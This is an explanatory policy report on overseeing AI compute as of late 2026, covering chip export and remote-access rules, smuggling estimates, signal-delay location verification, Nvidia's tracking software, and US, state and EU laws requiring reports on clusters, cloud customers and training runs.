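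A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives the equivalent as about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers rentals far too small for training a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them.

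Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sellers must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in the embargoed countries controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the rule presumes that the seller knows the sale needs a licence. This gives sellers a strong reason to keep records of who uses the chips as well as who buys them.

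The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The government therefore gets a regular record of those sales without having to approve each one.

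The licence requirement still applies after the chips are first sold. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, its operator needs a licence even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

Parts of the rule may change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable. BIS says the 2023 requirement always applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half the computing power. Companies that read the older text more narrowly may find that BIS considers them in violation.

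Even with these additions, the records have large gaps. An American company can buy a million chips for a site in the United States, such as Colossus 2, without an export licence. The licences also contain little information about Chinese chips, such as those Huawei makes. To know about all advanced AI projects, an overseer would need other sources for both.

### How many chips are diverted

Diversion means that chips reach a buyer or country the seller had no permission to supply. In the cases US authorities describe, the chips typically go first to a company in a permitted country, and someone then sends them on.

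Most public estimates of chip smuggling come from adding up known or alleged deals. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office cited evidence of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. The combined total of more than $800 million would buy about 27,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, or somewhat fewer if the money also paid for the rest of the server.

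Individual cases vary widely in size. Vietnam Star mentions Justice Department investigations into alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million in Nvidia chips to China, or about 5,000 chips at the same price. In March 2026, the department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. That could mean well over 60,000 chips, more than the senator's minimum for all eight networks. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a House committee's press release that describes these charges and a November 2025 indictment of three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. These accusations are not court findings.

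These figures are minimums because they leave out undetected deals. Subtracting the chips in known data centres from the number that factories have made could give a useful upper limit, but only if most owners registered their chips. Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so most of the difference would be legal chips at uncatalogued sites.

Even the minimum is large enough to matter, because a cluster of 30,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. The same House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model.

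A scandal in March 2026 over diverted servers from the American company Super Micro showed that a chip's designer may know little about where its chips go after they are sold. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, Nvidia said it had been unaware of the scheme and provides no service or support for diverted systems. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren disputed Nvidia's claims and asked the Commerce Department to suspend export licences for China and several countries in Southeast Asia. A sales record could not settle this dispute, because the original sale may have looked legitimate.

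### Measuring location by signal delay

Location verification checks where a chip is after the sale. In the best-known method, a landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds limits the distance to

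distance ≤ 100 × *t* km

Suppose an owner has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within about 400 km of the landmark. That area includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the result does not prove that the chip is in Singapore. But it does show that the chip is not in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

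Other delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. Cables do not run in straight lines, networks get congested, and the chip takes time to produce its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate. A slow reply is therefore a reason to measure again or send an inspector. If the Singapore landmark had received the reply after 40 milliseconds, the chip might still have been in the next building on a slow connection.

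The limit depends on the speed of the signal. Radio signals and lasers between satellites travel at close to 300,000 km per second, so a cautious overseer would allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip delay. In the example, the chip would be within 600 km, which still rules out China.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls combining these estimates a technical challenge, and notes that users near the border of a restricted country may need unusually high accuracy. Hanoi, for example, is only about 140 km from China. A landmark there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border. Many honest data centres would fail this test unless the landmark was very close to them.

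The method also depends on the chip's security. If someone extracts the secret key, a computer near the landmark can answer while the real chip works in another country. The key therefore has to stay secret even from an owner who can take the chip apart. The owner must also be unable to change the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) or reinstall an older version with a known weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that H100s appear to have some protection against this, but probably not enough, so the method might need new chips.

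Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon the method could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years and called the precision relatively low. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published more than a year later, proposes a firmware update for existing chips and a network of trusted landmarks near the main data-centre hubs. The papers differ partly because they address different opponents. A smuggler has to defeat the security of chips that someone else designed, while a state cheating on a treaty can assign a whole laboratory to extracting keys. Existing chips may therefore be secure enough against many smugglers but not secure enough for a treaty.

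Even a perfect location check would not show who is renting the chip, which is why the November rule concentrates on remote customers.

### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify the location of exported advanced AI chips. Chip makers would also have to report credible information that chips had reached prohibited users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

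The bill does not require signal-delay measurement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* quotes the version that passed the committee, which calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Eastland describes the later version as requiring either location tracking or an inventory monitoring mechanism. The difference could be important because an inventory system might only record the owner's claim about where a chip is, without testing it as a location check does.

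By November the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes growing pressure to keep it there after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy, an allegation that Beijing called unfounded. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the act in the final package. Congress still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, but the act was very likely to become law because Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

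The same package included two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more say over future changes to the export rules. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Two more bills were still pending. One, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate the renting of chips to Chinese companies, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House had passed it, but it had been waiting in the Senate for more than ten months. The November rule is already meant to do much of this by regulating chip sales, and the bill would give such rules a firmer legal basis.

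The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, relies on whistleblowers instead of hardware. A person whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10–30% of the fines collected, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Rewards would work well against diversion because a smuggling network needs drivers, warehouse staff and accountants, any of whom might report it for the reward. The bill still needed House approval.

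### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia long resisted tighter controls. It belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly technically infeasible. In 2025, it also led a campaign that removed the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones.

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that tracks the location of its data-centre chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. The software also monitors the chips' health and checks the system's integrity, so customers have reasons to install it that are unrelated to smuggling.

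On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made location-tracking software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server reports and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and will visit some customers after delivery.

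Nvidia has also set conditions on who may rent the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that partners must provide 51% of their services to customers who are not Chinese. This closely matches BIS's position that a data centre needs a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of it. Partners that refuse to install Fleet Intelligence lose their official status.

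Nvidia's announcement weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible, at least for cooperative customers. It is less clear how well the software would work against a deceptive customer, since the customer physically controls the machines and Nvidia has not disclosed what penalties it would impose. Coverage is also limited so far. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips, while Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100s.

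Another problem is that Nvidia would be checking its own customers. It would lose sales if it found too many violations, although it would also risk fines and new restrictions if it missed some. Inspectors could rely less on the company by running some of the landmark servers themselves and choosing which sites to visit.

### Tracking as compute security

Some strategists would use chip tracking for more than enforcing trade rules. A 2025 proposal for preventing a race to superintelligence calls for "compute security", ensuring that AI chips go to legitimate users for legitimate purposes. Governments would reliably know where the chips are and stop smuggling, much as they control the materials for nuclear weapons. The proposal would also protect the parameters of dangerous models from theft and prevent misuse of the models.

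Compute security is mainly a defence against terrorists and rogue states. Under the proposal, great powers would restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one country control over the rest. Such threats deter only governments that have something to lose and can weigh the consequences. They may not deter terrorists, so the proposal would keep terrorists from getting large numbers of chips.

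Tracking chips is a more realistic way to oversee the training of models than their use. A group that needs tens of thousands of chips for training has to deal with many suppliers, and a registry gives investigators many chances to notice the purchases. But a group that had stolen a finished model could buy the few chips it needed second-hand in small lots, so protecting the model from theft would matter more than tracking chips.

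The proposal also gives rivals a reason to distrust tracking. If states deter one another by threatening data centres, they could use a list of chip locations to choose targets. A government could reasonably let inspectors count its chips but refuse to let a foreign company see their locations continuously.

### China's complaint about back doors

In 2025, Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities" in its chips, according to Vietnam Star. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security. The fear is that a feature that reports a chip's location might also let the US government copy data or switch the chip off.

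Nvidia says its software has no "kill switch", according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. But this is the company's assurance about its own product. Whether the fear is justified depends on what the tracking feature can do.

Signal-delay verification needs very little access to a chip. The chip receives a random number and returns a signature, and its owner can block all other traffic with a firewall. One 256-byte reply every hour adds up to about 2 megabytes a year, far too little to copy a large model. A malicious chip might still hide an encryption key in its replies, since a key can be as short as 32 bytes. Designers could largely prevent this by using a type of signature with only one valid form for each random number, which leaves no room for a hidden message. The owner could then check every reply against the chip's public key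 before it leaves the building.

Owners have to place more trust in monitoring software. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects data on the machines' condition, and detailed readings could reveal how busy a data centre is or when it starts a large job. An owner can limit this risk by inspecting the outgoing data, if Nvidia documents what the software sends.

The objection is strongest against chips that respond to their own location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers chips that would restrict their own operation in places subject to export controls, which would work as a kill switch. A faulty location estimate could stop a hospital's computers, and an attacker who learned to forge the signal could stop many data centres at once. The Chip Security Act, as described so far, requires tracking or monitoring but not automatic shutdown, although it would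 also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

However, a Chinese buyer has to trust Nvidia to some extent even without location verification, because a manufacturer that can install new firmware on a chip can already change what the chip does. Location verification adds code that might contain mistakes and a legal duty that a government could later expand. Open designs and independent testing would help with the mistakes but would not reassure Beijing about future American laws. China could respond by relying on its own chips, which Nvidia's software and US export licences do not track.

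## Laws that make companies report clusters, customers and training runs

Export records contain little information about who is building AI inside the United States. Since 2023, US and European lawmakers have tried to make companies report such information directly. A law can require the owner of a cluster to declare it, a cloud provider to identify its customers, or a developer to report its models and training runs.

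Each type of law would reveal something different about the Stargate site in Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. If owners had to report clusters, Oracle would report the site's location and computing capacity, possibly before anyone had used it. Under a know-your-customer rule, Oracle would have to verify its tenant's identity, which matters more when the tenant is an obscure company with hidden owners. If developers had to report training runs, OpenAI would describe what it is training, how it protects the model and what its safety tests found.

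Officials could also compare cloud providers' reports with their customers' reports. If a provider reports that a customer used 100,000 chips for a month, and the customer has reported no training, officials could ask the customer to explain. There may be an innocent explanation, but hiding a training run would require both companies to lie. This comparison would not work for a developer that owns its cluster, as SpaceXAI does, because the developer would file all the reports itself.

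### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and cluster owners (Federal Register, 2023).

The developers were companies building, or showing an intent to build, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously endanger security or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training and the finished model from attack. They had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing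 events, or a model's ability to copy itself.

Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

Nobody can tell from a planned model's description whether it will endanger public health, so the order set numerical thresholds until the department wrote its own:

- A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.
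- A cluster counted if it was in a single data centre, had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 100,000 H100s. The order counted a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so owners could not subtract the time their chips spend waiting for data. A cluster of that size needs about 125 megawatts, not counting cooling, and could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

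No known cluster was that large even ten months after the order, but Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times the threshold.

The cluster definition had several gaps. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not specify the numerical precision at which to count operations. An owner who counted the faster 8-bit operations would reach the threshold with only about 50,000 H100s. An owner could also avoid the threshold by putting 60,000 chips in each of two buildings, even if a fast link let them work on the same model. And a cluster of 50,000 chips running at 16-bit precision could perform 10²⁶ operations in two months without reaching the threshold, so the government would have had to rely on the developer's report.

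The order also required the department to propose a rule making American cloud providers report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Until the department defined such models, a model counted only if it both needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. A model that a foreign customer trained on 50,000 rented H100s for two months would therefore not have counted.

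### The proposed quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. That September, it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024).

An organisation would have had to notify BIS by email if it had started, or planned to start within six months, training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. BIS would then have sent questions, and the organisation would have had 30 days to answer. After a notification, an organisation with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

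The requirement to report plans would matter more now than in 2024, because the largest site could finish such a run within days, and a report on past activity could come months too late. But even a report on plans would miss a run that a company planned and finished between two reporting dates.

BIS's new definition of a cluster no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre, so two linked buildings with 60,000 chips each would have counted as one cluster. It also raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, but still did not specify the numerical precision.

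The proposal also counted the computation in a training *run*, whereas the executive order had counted the computation that went into a *model*, and this change could have created a gap. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model initially and 5 × 10²⁵ to improve it later. The model's total is above 10²⁶, but if these are two separate runs, neither is. The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, which does not settle whether the later training is a separate run.

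The proposal also did not fully carry over the duty to report a cluster's location. It required BIS to ask about topics including training plans, security and test results, but not about a cluster's location or power. BIS could still have asked about these.

The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies had to report, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

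BIS relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries that support national defence. BIS argued that military suppliers would need reliable AI models, so the government had to know who was building them and how safe they were. The act also keeps the survey answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The power to collect information is a reasonable basis for requiring reports, but it would not have let BIS refuse permission for a training run.

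### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

Banks have long had to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. Providers would check the identity of customers who use enough compute to build a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government.

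Egan and Heim saw renting compute as an opportunity for oversight as well as a loophole in export controls. An exporter who has sold a chip cannot easily take it back, but a cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer uses and can cut off access at any time. The government could therefore restrict large training runs while leaving ordinary customers alone. Egan and Heim wanted the government to design the compute threshold with industry, update it as technology developed, and persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

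The comparison with banking has limits, because a bank can see who received a payment, while a cloud provider usually sees only how many chips a customer used and for how long. A customer who claims to be modelling the weather may be training a language model. But a small, unknown company that suddenly rents 50,000 chips is suspicious whatever it claims to be doing.

On 19 January 2021, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, which called for identity checks on some customers of American cloud services because foreign hackers were using those services (White House, 2021). Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined these checks with the reports on foreign training runs that Biden's order required.

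*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), copied in AGORA, a database of AI policies, would have required providers to determine whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were American before opening an account. A beneficial owner is someone who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and owners and record their names, addresses, payment details and contact information, as well as the internet address, date and time whenever they used the account. They would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

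The provider would keep these records, mainly for use in criminal investigations. But if it knew that a deal with a foreign person could lead to the training of a covered model, it would have to report this to the department within 15 days. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of AI chip, and any theft of or unauthorised access to model parameters in the previous four years.

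To make evasion difficult, the rule would require American providers to make their foreign resellers identify customers and report training runs too, and to stop supplying resellers that refused. An investor that gave a foreign start-up cloud credits instead of cash would also have to report if it had reason to believe the start-up would use them to train a covered model.

Penalties could reach the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations costs about $500 million, a provider that concealed such a run could face a $1 billion fine.

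But the rule would have given the government little information about American developers, because it exempted an account once the provider had established that the customer and its owners were American. An American company's training runs would have appeared only in its own quarterly reports.

### What remained after January 2025

President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. The quarterly reporting rule, meant to implement that order, was still only a proposal. The results of the 2024 survey were confidential, so the public never learned how many companies reported or what they reported.

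Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, and a March 2025 notice on GovInfo, the US government's document archive, continued the national emergency it depends on. The department could therefore still require cloud providers to identify foreign customers. The legal basis for requiring reports on foreign training runs was weaker because that requirement came from Biden's order. The rule was still a proposal when AGORA copied it in March 2025.

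In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks for information about finished models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that it encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier outline suggested 90 days. The order prohibits any requirement for a licence or advance approval.

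Access to a finished model lets the government run its own tests, which may be more informative than a developer's description. But the order is voluntary, and if a developer never plans to release a model, there is no release date to count back 30 days from. The order also does not require anyone to declare a cluster, so a federal official trying to locate the largest American clusters may still have to depend on voluntary disclosures, local permits and research groups such as Epoch AI.

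### Customers of foreign data centres

The export rule of November 2026 already requires customer checks at data centres abroad. It reverses BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power is not an export. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia and some of its neighbours had become leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies.

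A data centre above the rule's limit of about 750 H100s now has to check for users beyond the customers named in its contracts. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers access through intermediaries as well as direct rentals. Exporters have to keep records of the data centre's customer checks and tell buyers that a later change in use may need permission.

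WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that American-owned data centres abroad have no general exemption from the customer limit. The one exception is for computing used only in commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The exporter must report these arrangements to BIS. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the rule applies to customers from 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

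The limit is about 130 times lower than the cluster threshold in Biden's order because the order was meant to find sites that could train a frontier model in about a month, whereas the export rule is meant to stop particular countries from obtaining even much smaller amounts of advanced computing power. The export rule collects far more detail about a few customers and almost nothing about the rest.

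The rule does not require a licence when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, because installing a chip there is not an export. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer. Until the government adopts that proposal or something similar, foreign data centres may have to investigate their customers more thoroughly than American data centres do.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose all of it, especially since BIS had supported a bill to expand its powers. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS punish violations as well as issue licences. The House approved it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce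 it.

Nvidia has already warned buyers that the bill could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the bank JPMorgan thinks the United States might have to make Asian cloud providers verify their customers and obtain licences to enforce the bill. Foreign companies might be hard to compel, but the United States has considerable leverage because they need American chips.

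### California and New York

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required customer checks for all large users of compute. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it defined a cluster using the same 10²⁰ threshold as Biden's order.

When a customer used enough compute to train such a model, the cluster's operator would have had to:

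- obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- record the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, and when
- keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models

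These checks would have applied to Americans as well as foreigners, unlike those in the federal proposal. They would have covered only very large customers, which is close to what Egan and Heim wanted. But the attorney general would have had to ask for the records, and would first have needed some reason to suspect a particular operator or customer. The shutdown requirement went beyond tracking because it would have prepared operators to enforce a decision to stop.

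Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it focused on the size and cost of models instead of how people used them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection was to how the bill chose which models to regulate, and it is not an argument against requiring cluster operators to know their customers.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the requirement that large developers publish safety plans, whistleblower protections and the idea of a public computing cluster for researchers. It dropped the cost criterion, compulsory outside audits, the shutdown requirement and all duties on cluster operators.

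Under California's law on frontier models, the state learns about models mainly after developers have built them. A developer must publish a report about a new frontier model before releasing it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state could learn from these summaries about a powerful model that the public has never seen, but the law does not require developers to announce training runs or disclose which clusters they use.

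New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it uses the same thresholds as SB 53. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator. Registration gives officials a list of the largest developers before any incident occurs, which California lacks, though most of those developers will already be well known. Illinois legislators have also taken up SB 315, a bill on frontier developers.

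### The European Union's notification duty

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk means that the model's effects could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

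At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so a developer that waited to cross it before notifying the Commission could finish the run before the notice was due. But developers usually know a model's planned size and amount of training data in advance, and in its guidelines the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins. A developer that does so should notify the Commission before the run ends, and often before it starts.

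A developer can argue that its model exceeds the threshold without posing systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model dangerous enough. This partly answers Newsom's objection to thresholds, because officials can consider a specialised model's abilities as well as its size. But they first have to learn about the smaller model from some other source.

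The Act covers models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they train them. A company therefore cannot avoid notification by training a model outside Europe, but it may be able to do so by keeping the model for its own use outside Europe. The Act does not create a register of clusters. Developers must document how much computation and energy a model took, and the Commission can ask to see this, but it cannot use the Act to find a large cluster that has no customers yet.

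This was the position in December 2026:

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who reports | What they report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Owner or buyer | Existence, location, capacity | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Developer | Training plans, security, test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
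| Proposed federal cloud rule | Any foreign account, and large foreign training runs | Cloud provider | Training runs; identity records stay with the provider | Proposed in January 2024, not adopted |
| US remote-access rule | About 750 H100s for customers from certain countries | Chip seller or foreign data centre | Licence applications; records of customer checks | In force since November 2026 |
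| California SB 1047 | Enough compute to train a covered model | Cluster operator | Customer records, on request | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Developer | Safety plans, new models, incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Developer | Registration, safety plans, incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
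| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Developer | Notice of the model; technical details on request | In force |

No law in the table that is in force makes the owner of a large cluster report it simply because it is large.

### Why laws use compute thresholds

A developer can usually calculate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but it can be much less sure whether the model will help someone build a weapon. A threshold also holds every company to the same standard and leaves less to an official's judgement.

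Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, which is why Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models.

How much a threshold's errors matter depends on what the law requires of companies above it. If they only have to file a report, the developer of a harmless large model does some extra paperwork, and the government knows no less about a dangerous small model than it would without the law. If they need permission or face heavy liability, mistakes in either direction are much more serious. A crude threshold is therefore easier to defend in the proposed federal reporting rule than it was in SB 1047.

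Most of the laws also provide for revision. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, and the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds. SB 53 requires a state agency to review its definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. These revisions become more urgent as algorithms improve.

### Cost, confidentiality and customers who leave

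Cloud companies object to the cost of customer checks, and this objection applies much more strongly to the 2024 federal proposal than to the quarterly reports. The proposal required companies to report training runs only for large models, but its identity checks had no minimum size and covered even free trials. A foreign student renting one small server for a website would have had to provide the same basic information as a company renting 100,000 chips.

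Large providers already collect much of this information to bill customers and prevent fraud. A small hosting company might have to build a verification system from scratch. The proposal let resellers adopt their supplier's system and could exempt providers with a good programme for preventing abuse. This would help, but a high threshold, as in SB 1047, would help much more. Someone who rents enough chips for 10²⁶ operations is spending hundreds of millions of dollars, so checking their identity adds almost nothing to the cost.

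The threshold would also address much of the objection from civil-liberties groups. Dissidents and journalists abroad use American servers partly because they do not trust their own governments, and a leaked record of every time they used an account could endanger them. Americans would lose some privacy too, because providers have to identify customers to learn which ones are American. The proposal required providers to restrict access to these records, but not collecting them would remove the risk of a leak. Identity checks on small accounts may still help against hackers, as Trump intended in his 2021 order, but they add little to oversight of advanced AI.

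A threshold does not protect the largest customers' trade secrets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to AI developers while building their own models. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign developer might have had to tell one of these companies how large its next model would be and when training would end, so that the provider could report it. It would be better if the provider reported the customer's identity and the number of chips it rented, and the developer sent everything else directly to the government. Officials could still compare the two reports, and the provider would learn little new, though the developer would still have to trust the government to keep its secrets.

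Customers might also move to providers in countries without such rules, in which case American providers would lose business and the government would no longer receive information about those customers. The 2024 proposal addressed this risk by requiring the Commerce Department to consider whether special restrictions on particular foreign customers would put American cloud companies at a significant competitive disadvantage before it could impose them.

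The November 2026 rule reduces this risk by covering American chips in data centres abroad, so a Chinese company gains little by moving from a provider in Singapore to one in Dubai. Under the EU's rules, a developer that wants European customers has to notify the Commission wherever it trains. But a company that rents Chinese chips and sells nothing in Europe could avoid both. Those chips may be slower and scarcer, which limits how many customers will leave for now. The pressure to leave will grow as Chinese chips improve. Egan and Heim's scheme therefore depends on the compatible rules they call for in other countries, which the United States cannot bring about by issuing a regulation.

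## Checking what a cluster is used for

An overseer may know who owns or rents a cluster without knowing what it is computing. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for crime takes the same hardware as training one for a useful purpose. The two differ at most in their code and data, which developers least want to show anyone. A check on use therefore has to establish a narrow fact, such as that no training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing the code or data.

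Some methods infer the work from outward signs such as power draw. Others make the developer prove what it did.

### What a cloud provider can already see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the records that cloud companies have about their customers:

| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
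| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records alone are enough to clear most customers. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of peak speed perform about 2.4 × 10²² operations, which is too few to train a frontier model.

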